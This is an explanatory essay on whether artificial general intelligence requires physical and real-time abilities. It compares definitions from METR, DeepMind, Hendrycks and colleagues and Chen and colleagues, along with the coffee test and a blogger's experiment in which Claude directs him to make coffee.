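# Whether general intelligence requires physical and real-time ability, and how current AI systems measure up

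## What the question asks: a threshold and three kinds of task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. AI researchers have used the term since about 2002, and several companies now give AGI as their goal. Definitions differ on which human abilities count and how good the system must be at them. Some cover only work with information, such as proving theorems or writing software, while others also cover action in the physical world. Definitions can also differ on whether the system must act before the situation changes. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", according to Huxiu's Chinese-language commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). A listener could have accepted every test result behind that remark and still rejected it by applying a different threshold, meaning a stated line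 that a system must reach before it counts as generally intelligent.

### Domain coverage and performance level

Anyone who sets such a threshold has to choose a domain coverage and a performance level. Domain coverage is the range of tasks that count. Performance level is how well the system must do those tasks, and compared with whom: the average adult, an expert, or every human alive. Often a single phrase contains both. In *AGI*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of "non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that last months. Here "non-physical" sets the coverage and "expert" sets the level, and either could be changed without changing the other.

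In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that grades AI systems by how well they perform non-physical tasks. The levels run from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled humans, to "Superhuman", better than all skilled humans. However, Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the DeepMind paper does not specify which tasks to test, or how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one.

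Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, chose much wider coverage. He claimed in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people perform for pay. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this as their practical goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested testing the idea by writing a vocational exam for each economically important job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. The test compares AI with a whole workforce instead of one person, which changes the performance level required, even though it looks like a change of coverage.

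### Where the result lies, and when the action must come

Three kinds of task recur in the dispute. In a cognitive task, a system takes in and produces information. It needs no body and can think slowly without doing worse. A physical task requires a change in the material world, such as a shirt being folded. In a real-time task, the situation keeps changing while the system decides, so an otherwise correct action can fail because it comes too late.

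"Physical" describes where a task's result lies, and "real-time" describes when the action must come. A task can have both properties, one, or neither, so these three kinds of task are not separate categories to score one by one.

| | The situation waits | The situation keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is information** | Proving a theorem | Bidding in a live auction |
| **The result is a change in the material world** | Assembling a bookcase with no deadline | Driving in traffic |

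Only the theorem is a cognitive task in the strict sense. MIRI's example of a vocational exam, the US commercial driver's licence exam, falls in two opposite corners of the table, with the written test alongside the theorem and the driving test alongside the traffic.

Definitions tend to leave unclear whether they include the auction. Read literally, METR's "non-physical work" covers the whole top row of the table, but most of METR's examples, such as legal analysis and drug discovery, are jobs in which an answer keeps most of its value if it comes an hour later. Someone who says a system can do "all cognitive work" may or may not be including bidding in an auction.

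The columns also differ from the rows in that greater speed can move a task from the right-hand column to the left, but not from the bottom row to the top. A task's column depends on the system's latency, the time between an observation and the system's response to it, relative to the pace of events. A system with a latency of ten seconds can play chess by post but cannot catch a cup as it slides off a tray. When latency is low enough, very little changes while the system decides, so the task belongs in the left-hand column.

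### Coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in a 2007 interview with PC World that no robot would ever enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. His prediction became a test in October 2009 at a workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee, where one participant wrote rules for it and published them in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It must knock or ring, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robotics, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

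Adams and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop's results, offered the coffee test as an equivalent of the Turing test for "embodied" AGI, meaning a system with a body through which it perceives and acts. They used a ten-year-old as the human benchmark, and estimated that the child could manage the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice. The coffee test therefore has wide coverage and a low performance level, while METR's definition has narrow coverage and a high performance level. A system could meet either standard without the abilities the other requires, such as handling a kettle or working on a months-long software project.

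The argument that making coffee shows *general* ability rests on cost. The Foresight report points out that engineers could program most of the skills by hand, but that it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. The only economical way to pass the test is therefore to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other chores too. This argument fails if someone wants to pass the test for its own sake. MIRI notes that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, yet Google built one with the help of what MIRI calls "cheats", such as precise maps of almost every road, made in advance. A firm with scans of enough kitchens might pass the coffee test in a similar way.

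The example helps sort out definitions because it combines several separate abilities. The robot needs to know what instant coffee is and what a kettle does. It has to search for the kitchen, the cupboard and the jar, and plan its steps so that the water boils before the robot pours it. It has to grasp objects and unscrew the lid of a jar it has never handled. It also needs timing. Adams and colleagues mention pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, which may require the robot to constantly watch and adjust, because the coffee keeps rising while the robot works out what to do.

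In 2025 a London blogger, philh, separated some of these pieces by doing the physical work himself and leaving the knowledge, the search and the plan to an AI model. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, he sent photographs of his flat to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried out the instructions it returned. Claude is a language model, an AI model trained mainly to predict text and now usually able to take images as well.

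Claude did worst at searching. It apparently mistook a lab coat on a door for a washing machine, and it sent Phil to several wrong rooms before he reached the kitchen. There it mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a jar of cocoa for instant coffee, though it corrected the cocoa mistake from the next photograph. It never asked for a picture of the counter where the real kettle stood. Its practical knowledge was better. It had Phil boil water in the saucepan when they couldn't find a kettle. When he reported the sound of gas but no flame, it told him to turn the knob off immediately, but then wrongly concluded that the stove needed a lighter. Phil got his coffee and, after improving the taste himself, called it perfectly okay.

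This was one run in one flat, with a free model that newer ones have since surpassed, and Phil admits that he gave a few hints. No person was tested in Claude's role for comparison. One commenter guessed that a moderately skilled person would do better, but by less than one might think, and another said that working from occasional still photographs would be a real challenge for anyone giving directions. The run is a poor measurement, but it does show that a system can fail the coffee test for reasons unrelated to hands, and that a system without hands can pass most of it.

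The set-up also removed nearly all the time pressure. Phil got bored after finding the jar, stopped, and resumed the task a few days later, and the delay did no harm. The gas was an exception, because once he had turned the knob, otherwise good advice would have been bad if it came ten minutes late, even though it was only a line of text. That moment belongs in the same cell of the table as the auction, although most people would call the task as a whole physical.

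### How the term arose and what dropped out of it

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He applied the term to AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine or a factory and piloting an airplane. This early definition therefore covered both speed and the control of physical machinery, although Gubrud wrote of replacing human brains and did not mention hands.

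Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable machines under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the name but liked it better than the other suggestions. Huxiu dates the choice to 2002. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's use only afterwards.

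The group wanted a name for an old ambition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had expressed the older, broader ambition in 1970, when he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Greasing a car and fighting require a body, and fighting also requires moving quickly.

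According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks, as it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Other definitions, including the one in OpenAI's Charter, refer to economically valuable work.

A criterion of paid work excludes Minsky's joke and his fight, at least for people who do neither professionally, but it still includes greasing cars unless someone adds the word "non-physical". The changes also did not come in a neat order. Nilsson's criterion of paid work dates from 2005, before Wozniak's remark about coffee. The roadmap by Adams and colleagues includes both the coffee test and a school scenario in which the software takes part in lessons through a simulated classroom and does not need to process video,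 recognise speech or keep its balance. Mitchell is describing a drift in common usage, and researchers never agreed to remove physical ability from the definition.

The difficulty behind the drift is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988. Tasks that are easy for humans tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse is often true. Computers did complex mathematics long before most robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless because they have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes people effort. If he was right, human effort is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task takes, and a definition that drops the physical tasks drops some of the hardest ones. However, the paradox describes what engineers have found hard to build,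 and that changes over time. One roboticist, who used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away, told Scientific American that a robot spreading peanut butter on bread worked "way better than I expected".

Even people who complain about lowered standards for AGI now tend to leave out physical ability. The DeepLearning.AI article *how to test for artificial general intelligence* objects that businesses set a much lower bar when they promise AGI within a few quarters. It defines AGI as AI that can do any *intellectual* task that a human can. The article objects to the lower level of performance but takes for granted that only intellectual tasks count.

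### Model, harness and system

Before his experiment, Phil weakly predicted that the models would have the ability to direct him but that the web interface would fail to bring it out. He was distinguishing the model from the harness, which verdicts on AGI often conflate. A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The system is the model and harness together, plus any cameras, motors and grippers. In Phil's flat, the harness was a chat application, and Phil took the place of this hardware.

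The harness can greatly affect results even when no body is involved. Huxiu reports that the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, can differ by 37 percentage points on the same set of problems depending on the interface. A robot can fail in more ways. It may drop a cup because of a bad plan, a weak gripper or a delay in transmitting the camera image. The system fails to deliver the coffee in all three cases, but only the bad plan is the model's fault.

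A harness can also do too much. Adams and colleagues worried that someone might handle a long list of AGI tasks by writing a separate specialised program for each and joining them in a "simplistic harness" that picks the right one. They did not rule out that human intelligence is built somewhat like this, but they preferred to test systems in environments that nobody had fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. The test in an unfamiliar kitchen follows the same principle.

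## The view that cognitive tasks are enough

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave motor skill and touch out of their definition because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the parts that make a robot move). On this view, a physical test measures a system's hardware as well as its thinking, and only the thinking bears on general intelligence. If a robot drops a cup, for example, a weak gripper may be to blame, so the failure is poor evidence about the robot's intelligence.

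Someone can hold this view and still believe that bodies matter for learning. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, allow that a system may need contact with the physical world to learn what some cognitive tasks require. Physical experience would then be part of training, but the test for AGI could still consist of questions and answers. For example, a model might learn from robot recordings how a full glass behaves on a tilted tray, then take the test without a robot.

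When examiners mark a pupil's essay, they already separate the writing from the hand movements used to produce it. A pupil who breaks a wrist and has to dictate has not become worse at composing essays. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that people normally produce text through movements such as typing, whereas an AI system can output it directly.

The argument works best when thinking can be clearly separated from hardware, which is sometimes not possible. For example, a robot may spill coffee because its software misjudges how fast the cup is filling. A definition of general intelligence that leaves out physical tasks leaves out this software error as well as failures caused by weak grippers.

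### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions of artificial general intelligence before proposing their 2023 scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". One was the description Legg and Goertzel gave when they popularised the term, of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean "non-physical", so their scheme, like METR's definition, can include real-time tasks such as bidding in a live auction.

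The full scheme is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult, and the higher rows require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. Each task's comparison group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is in the top row of the narrow column.

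A general system's level depends on how well it does on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they called these systems "Emerging AGI". They thought that the next level, "Competent AGI", came closest to what many earlier authors had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Their September 2025 revision renamed one level but kept the 2023 ratings, so it can't be used to place current models.

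Morris and colleagues suggest that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. By this reasoning, a theorem-prover that learned to make coffee would become more general. The new skill would not count on their grid, however, because the general column lists only non-physical tasks.

They give two brief reasons, that most definitions already focus on non-physical tasks and that physical abilities seem to lag behind the others. The first describes how people use the term, and the second could equally support the conclusion that AI systems are not yet general. A better reason might come from another of their principles, that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it. This is a reason not to require a body for acquiring knowledge, since a system might acquire the same knowledge in another way. But it is not a reason to exclude physical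 tasks such as making coffee, which are things a system does. To exclude making coffee, one also has to claim that it reveals nothing about intelligence that a written test would miss.

Morris and colleagues are stricter about metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They require a general system to be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. When Claude directed a blogger around his flat in search of coffee, it never asked for a photograph of the counter where the kettle stood. The blogger did all the physical work, but this omission still counts against Claude under a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

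According to Morris and colleagues, finding tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI. Because they count only non-physical tasks, laundry, plumbing and other physical tasks cannot serve as counterexamples. They leave open which non-physical tasks to test, but guess that an AGI would have to pass a very high share of them, though less than 100%.

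### Ten abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues supplied a much more specific list in October 2025. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a single well-educated adult, which is a far lower standard than passing an exam for every job in the economy. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, co-authored this narrower definition, although in 2022 he had included cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests of AGI, as Morris and colleagues relate.

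The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as visual processing, which divides into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues test the narrow abilities separately because a system might pass a more general task by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

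Each of the ten broad abilities carries ten points, because the authors wanted to reward breadth. They divided those points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, deduction carries two points, induction four, understanding other people's beliefs two, planning one, and working out an unstated rule from feedback one. A tester gives the system tasks of each kind and awards points for the abilities it shows. The points add up to a percentage, and only 100% counts as AGI. The test has no fixed set of questions, so testers can bring in better ones later, but the scores can also depend on their judgement.

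| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
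| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, with the largest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories and zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Hendrycks and colleagues still displayed the same scores for these two models on their website in August 2026. The scores do not cover GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals.

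GPT-4's score also shows how hard it is to test a mind without testing its sensors. As Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it, the model could not take in images or sound, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing. Few people would say that someone who lost both sight and hearing had lost a fifth of their general intelligence. If a system can lose points for lacking image input, the wish to ignore sensors cannot fully explain why the list omits touch. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their visual tasks require a lot of thought, such as working out which flat pattern folds into a cube, but unscrewing an unfamiliar lid may require thought too.

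The test still uses pictures to assess some knowledge of physical action. In one task, the system has to identify the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, without having to close it.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues in effect covers cognitive tasks and some simple real-time ones, but no physical ones. Speed carries as many points as mathematics, and the speed tasks include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Performance on these tasks depends partly on computer chips and network connections, so the argument against testing grippers seems to apply to them too.

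### The claim that current models already qualify

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in the journal Nature, argued that the answer is yes. Their argument appears in an account by Johnson, who wrote about it for the University of California, and in extracts and comments on a philosophy news site, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. It has roughly these steps:

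1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial ability within them.
2. Individual humans have general intelligence. It therefore cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual human has either. It also need not work in the way a human brain does.
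3. People recognise general intelligence in one another from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
4. A fair assessment of machines uses the same kind of evidence.
5. Current language models supply that evidence, and supply more of it than people usually ask of one another.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current language models have general intelligence. Inferring intelligence from behaviour is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the observations. If a stranger answers hard questions in several fields and explains the answers when challenged, intelligence is normally a better explanation than luck.

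Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test requires. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier, expert performance, includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

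They answer the objection that models lack bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it, so they would presumably drop the speed tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues include. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

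Hendrycks and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion four months earlier, although they too left out physical tasks. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also set different thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes any system that cannot form lasting memories, however well it does elsewhere, while Chen and colleagues hold that strong evidence from many fields can be enough.

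David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compared the weaknesses of language models to neurological deficits such as those in Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He did not think such deficits would deprive a person of general intelligence. That seems right, but a person with severe amnesia would not match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities. General intelligence is therefore a lower threshold than matching a well-educated adult, even when both cover only cognitive tasks.

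### How much behaviour can prove

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected at Daily Nous that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He imagined an enormous table containing a suitable reply to every possible typed input. A computer using this table could handle any task that works through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers. He argued that we are justified in inferring other people's intelligence from their behaviour because we already know they have human brains. Similarly, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is not enough if the shopper knows that people have been making convincing imitations.

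The table example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that language models lack it. Maudlin acknowledges that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so a language model cannot be storing every reply in advance. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but here he assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

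His remark about background knowledge is harder to answer. A student who solves an olympiad problem has seen relatively few others, whereas a model may have trained on a near copy of the same problem, so memory could plausibly explain its success instead of intelligence. The expert-tier results are evidence of intelligence only to the extent that the problems were new to the model, which has to be checked for each test.

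Maudlin's objection affects only some of the views that exclude physical tasks. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, and treat whether it thinks as a separate question. Under their definition, a look-up table that could do every non-physical task would count as AGI, strange as this sounds. Chen and colleagues are more vulnerable to the objection because they claim that the models are intelligent and rely on inferring this from behaviour.

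Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not set their own goals. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when consulted. Conner's objection to their treatment of disembodied minds also applies here, because such a being may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, and the claim of general intelligence is the one that needs support. Morris and colleagues would probably accept that an oracle could be generally intelligent, since they rate autonomy on a separate scale and allow for an AGI whose developers choose not to let it act alone.

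On hallucinations, Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and state them with confidence. A commenter replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their own answers are likely to be weak, but claimed that a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. If so, the weakness is in metacognition and would count against a model even under the non-physical criteria of Morris and colleagues. But the commenter gives no measurements, and "completely" is surely too strong.

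P.D. Magnus (2026), in *Turing cycles*, finds more fault with the question than with the argument. He complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though they explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. He attributes the rise of "AGI" to marketing, which had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. This history fits poorly with the term's origin among Goertzel and his friends, but Magnus's claim about what the term suggests to readers now is stronger.

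His deeper objection is that human-level intelligence is itself a tangle of related abilities. If he is right, the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues partly agree, since they admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They still think some cases are clear, because humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not. But a system with expert mathematics and no lasting memory is not obviously close to either example, so comparing it with them may not settle whether it has general intelligence.

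### A profile in place of a verdict

A month after the Nature article, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that fits Magnus's description better. It gives each system a profile of strengths and weaknesses, with no overall score. Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 grid.

The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text, speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties. The authors call the list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it.

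Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They have a third party check the tasks and keep them private so that the system cannot have trained on the answers. This addresses the worry about memorised olympiad problems. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, and work out what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty.

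This human standard differs from both earlier ones. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult. A system could beat the median secondary-school graduate at chemistry and still do worse than the median chemist, so the 50th percentile is much easier to reach in the 2026 framework than in Morris and colleagues' 2023 grid.

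Burnell and colleagues do not name a percentile at which a system becomes an AGI. They say a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything people can do.

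The paper contains no results for real systems, and its sample profiles are hypothetical. Good tests were still missing for many of the faculties it lists. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes and planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

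Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They still want testers to measure it across all the tasks, since a self-driving car, for example, must spot hazards in time to avoid them. Advocates of a purely cognitive standard have treated speed in at least three ways: as a tenth of the score, as a separate measurement, and as no part of general intelligence.

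The cognitive framework proposed by Burnell and colleagues does not entirely exclude the body. They mention that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could help a system with cooking or manufacturing, but they leave these senses undeveloped because their importance for intelligence is unclear. They do include motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, and list it under generation with writing and speech. The 2023 grid had no place for this ability. In the new framework, a model with no body might lose marks for lacking motor control, or might still beat most people at generation by writing and speaking well. The outcome depends on how testers combine the tasks within a faculty, which the framework does not specify.

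## The view that a general intelligence must act in the physical world

People who say that a general intelligence needs a body may be making either of two claims. The coverage claim is about the meaning of "general". It holds that a general system must be able to do what humans can do, including physical tasks. The formation claim is that general intelligence cannot arise without a body, whatever tasks it is later tested on. Evidence about how systems learn can count for or against the formation claim, because it is about where abilities come from.

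Suppose engineers trained a system entirely on text, connected it to a robot for the first time, and found that it cooked and cleaned as well as a person. The system would meet the coverage claim's requirement and refute the formation claim. Now suppose a robot learned about the world by moving around in it for twenty years, and its owner then removed its arms and wheels. Under the formation claim, the robot could still be generally intelligent, but it would not meet the coverage claim's requirement because it could no longer do anything physical.

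In a short position essay, *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue both that AGI "cannot emerge" in a system without embodiment and that only success in the real world would convince most researchers that a system has AGI. Some of their arguments support a different claim from the one intended. For example, they argue that AGI requires embodiment because people mainly want AGI so that they can have robots that do anything a human can. That is a reason to want physical skill, but it doesn't show how a system must acquire its intelligence.

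### Which physical abilities should count

The coverage claim rests on three premises: that an AGI's abilities must be as broad as a human's, that human abilities include physical skills such as cooking and nursing, and that there is no good reason to leave those skills out. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that learning, planning and reasoning belong to AGI, while navigation and motor control belong to robotics. They reply that the same argument could exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. AI researchers spent decades on abstract reasoning, and Tan and Jaiswal think the researchers' abstractions left out much of what makes real problems hard. Their reply has some force against Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out touch but give a fifth of their points to seeing and hearing.

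Tan and Jaiswal also argue that good planning depends on physical facts. A route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the load, and a child-sized robot has different options from a giant one. But a planner could learn the ceiling heights and floor strengths from a building survey. The example shows that a general planner needs physical knowledge, which can be tested in writing, but it doesn't settle whether the planner also needs physical skill.

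The third premise, as stated, also covers too much. People can give blood, keep a baby warm with their own heat, and hold a door shut by leaning on it. Nobody thinks a machine must do these things to be intelligent. Defenders of the coverage claim therefore need a rule for which physical tasks count. A natural rule is to count a task to the extent that success depends on choosing well from moment to moment. This excludes giving blood but includes pouring coffee, because the robot has to decide when to stop tilting the pot. The revised claim is narrower than "everything humans do" and easier to defend.

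### The paralysed thinker

In a passage that a commenter quotes at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues argue that the embodiment objection reflects an "anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. They say people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, a brain kept alive in a vat, or something that answered every question accurately but never moved. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

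Daniel Story, another commenter there, found this puzzling. Chen and colleagues start by describing AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which makes humans the standard. If motor control is one of those tasks, the alien may be very intelligent and still lack AGI by their own description. They could answer that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. They could also deny that motor control is cognitive, but then they would be assuming what their opponents dispute.

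Stephen Hawking is a stronger counterexample to the coverage claim than the alien, because nearly everyone agrees that a person with severe paralysis has general intelligence. If general intelligence requires physical ability, Hawking apparently lost his general intelligence as his disease progressed, which is absurd.

One way to reconcile this view with paralysis is to distinguish the skill of directing a movement from the muscles that carry it out. Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that carry commands to the muscles, but a person with the disease may still know how to direct a movement that their body cannot make. In 2012 American researchers reported that a woman who had been unable to move her limbs since a stroke almost fifteen years earlier had used a robot arm controlled by her brain signals to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. A language model connected to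 the same arm might have no comparable skill. On this reading, paralysis can leave the skill intact, and the coverage claim requires only the skill.

This helps, but it probably doesn't save the claim in its original form. Some people with brain damage have apraxia and can no longer perform skilled movements even though their muscles work. They have lost the skill itself, but few people would say that they have lost general intelligence. As with severe amnesia, the threshold matters. The coverage claim is implausible if the threshold is general intelligence as people ascribe it to individuals, but quite reasonable if the threshold is abilities as broad as those of a typical human.

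The Hawking example does much less to undermine the formation claim. Will Conner, who quoted the reply at Daily Nous, complained that it seemed to compare Hawking with a brain in a vat, as though he had not been an embodied human being. A defender of the formation claim could add that Hawking fell ill in his early twenties, after two decades of learning by walking, writing and handling things. The brain in the vat presumably once sat in a head, and the alien presumably had ancestors with bodies. Chen and colleagues' examples all concern what a mind can do without moving now, and none describes a mind that formed without a body.

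People who have never been able to move much are a better test. Some children have muscle diseases so severe that they never crawl or walk, and many of them still learn to talk and reason normally. This is evidence against any version of the formation claim that makes crawling or walking necessary. But these children can see, hear and feel, and when they look at a toy, someone may bring it closer. No human grows up without a body, so human cases can't settle the strongest version of the claim, though language models come closer to settling it.

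### Remote control and missing hands

A surgeon who operates through a robot in another city is doing a physical task, even though her hands never touch the patient. The coverage claim should therefore require only that a mind can sense and act in some physical place, even a distant one. The example doesn't bear directly on the formation claim, because the surgeon learned her trade in her own body.

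A hospital manager who orders the operation also brings about a physical result, but the surgeon supplies the skill by controlling the movement from moment to moment. Claude was in the manager's position when it directed Phil to the coffee, since Phil already knew how to unscrew a lid. If giving such directions made a system physically able, anyone who could phone a plumber would count as physically able too.

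In February 2026 a programmer who calls himself Gordon argued in *AGI is Here* that the newest language models could think, plan and achieve goals. He saw room for debate only about his fourth criterion, that a system should be flexible enough to attempt most tasks a human can, because he could make a peanut butter sandwich and the models could not. He attributed this limitation to the models' harnesses. He was confident that, given a few weeks and "some advances in robotics", people could use the existing models to make sandwiches, though this might take a great deal of computing power.

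Gordon's prediction might be right without showing that the models already had the ability, because those advances in robotics could involve a great deal of added work. If engineers had to train a second model to spread the peanut butter, the finished system could make a sandwich, but the language model would have contributed only the recipe and perhaps the plan. If the language model itself learned to control the arm after a few minutes of practice, his diagnosis would be much more plausible. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how much people had to add to the language model.

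### Physical AGI

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines physical AGI as an artificial system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. The system must be able to solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. Because the term specifies "physical" AGI, someone can accept it as a goal without denying that a system with no physical skill might be an AGI of another kind.

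The Shanghai team's definition of physical AI covers any system that senses physical conditions, acts on them and adjusts its behaviour according to the result. The system doesn't have to be a humanoid robot, or even have a single body. A controller that uses magnets to shape the superheated gas in a fusion reactor qualifies, and a traffic-management system could too if it changed the signals and responded to the resulting traffic. Both examples are far from physical AGI because each handles a narrow range of problems.

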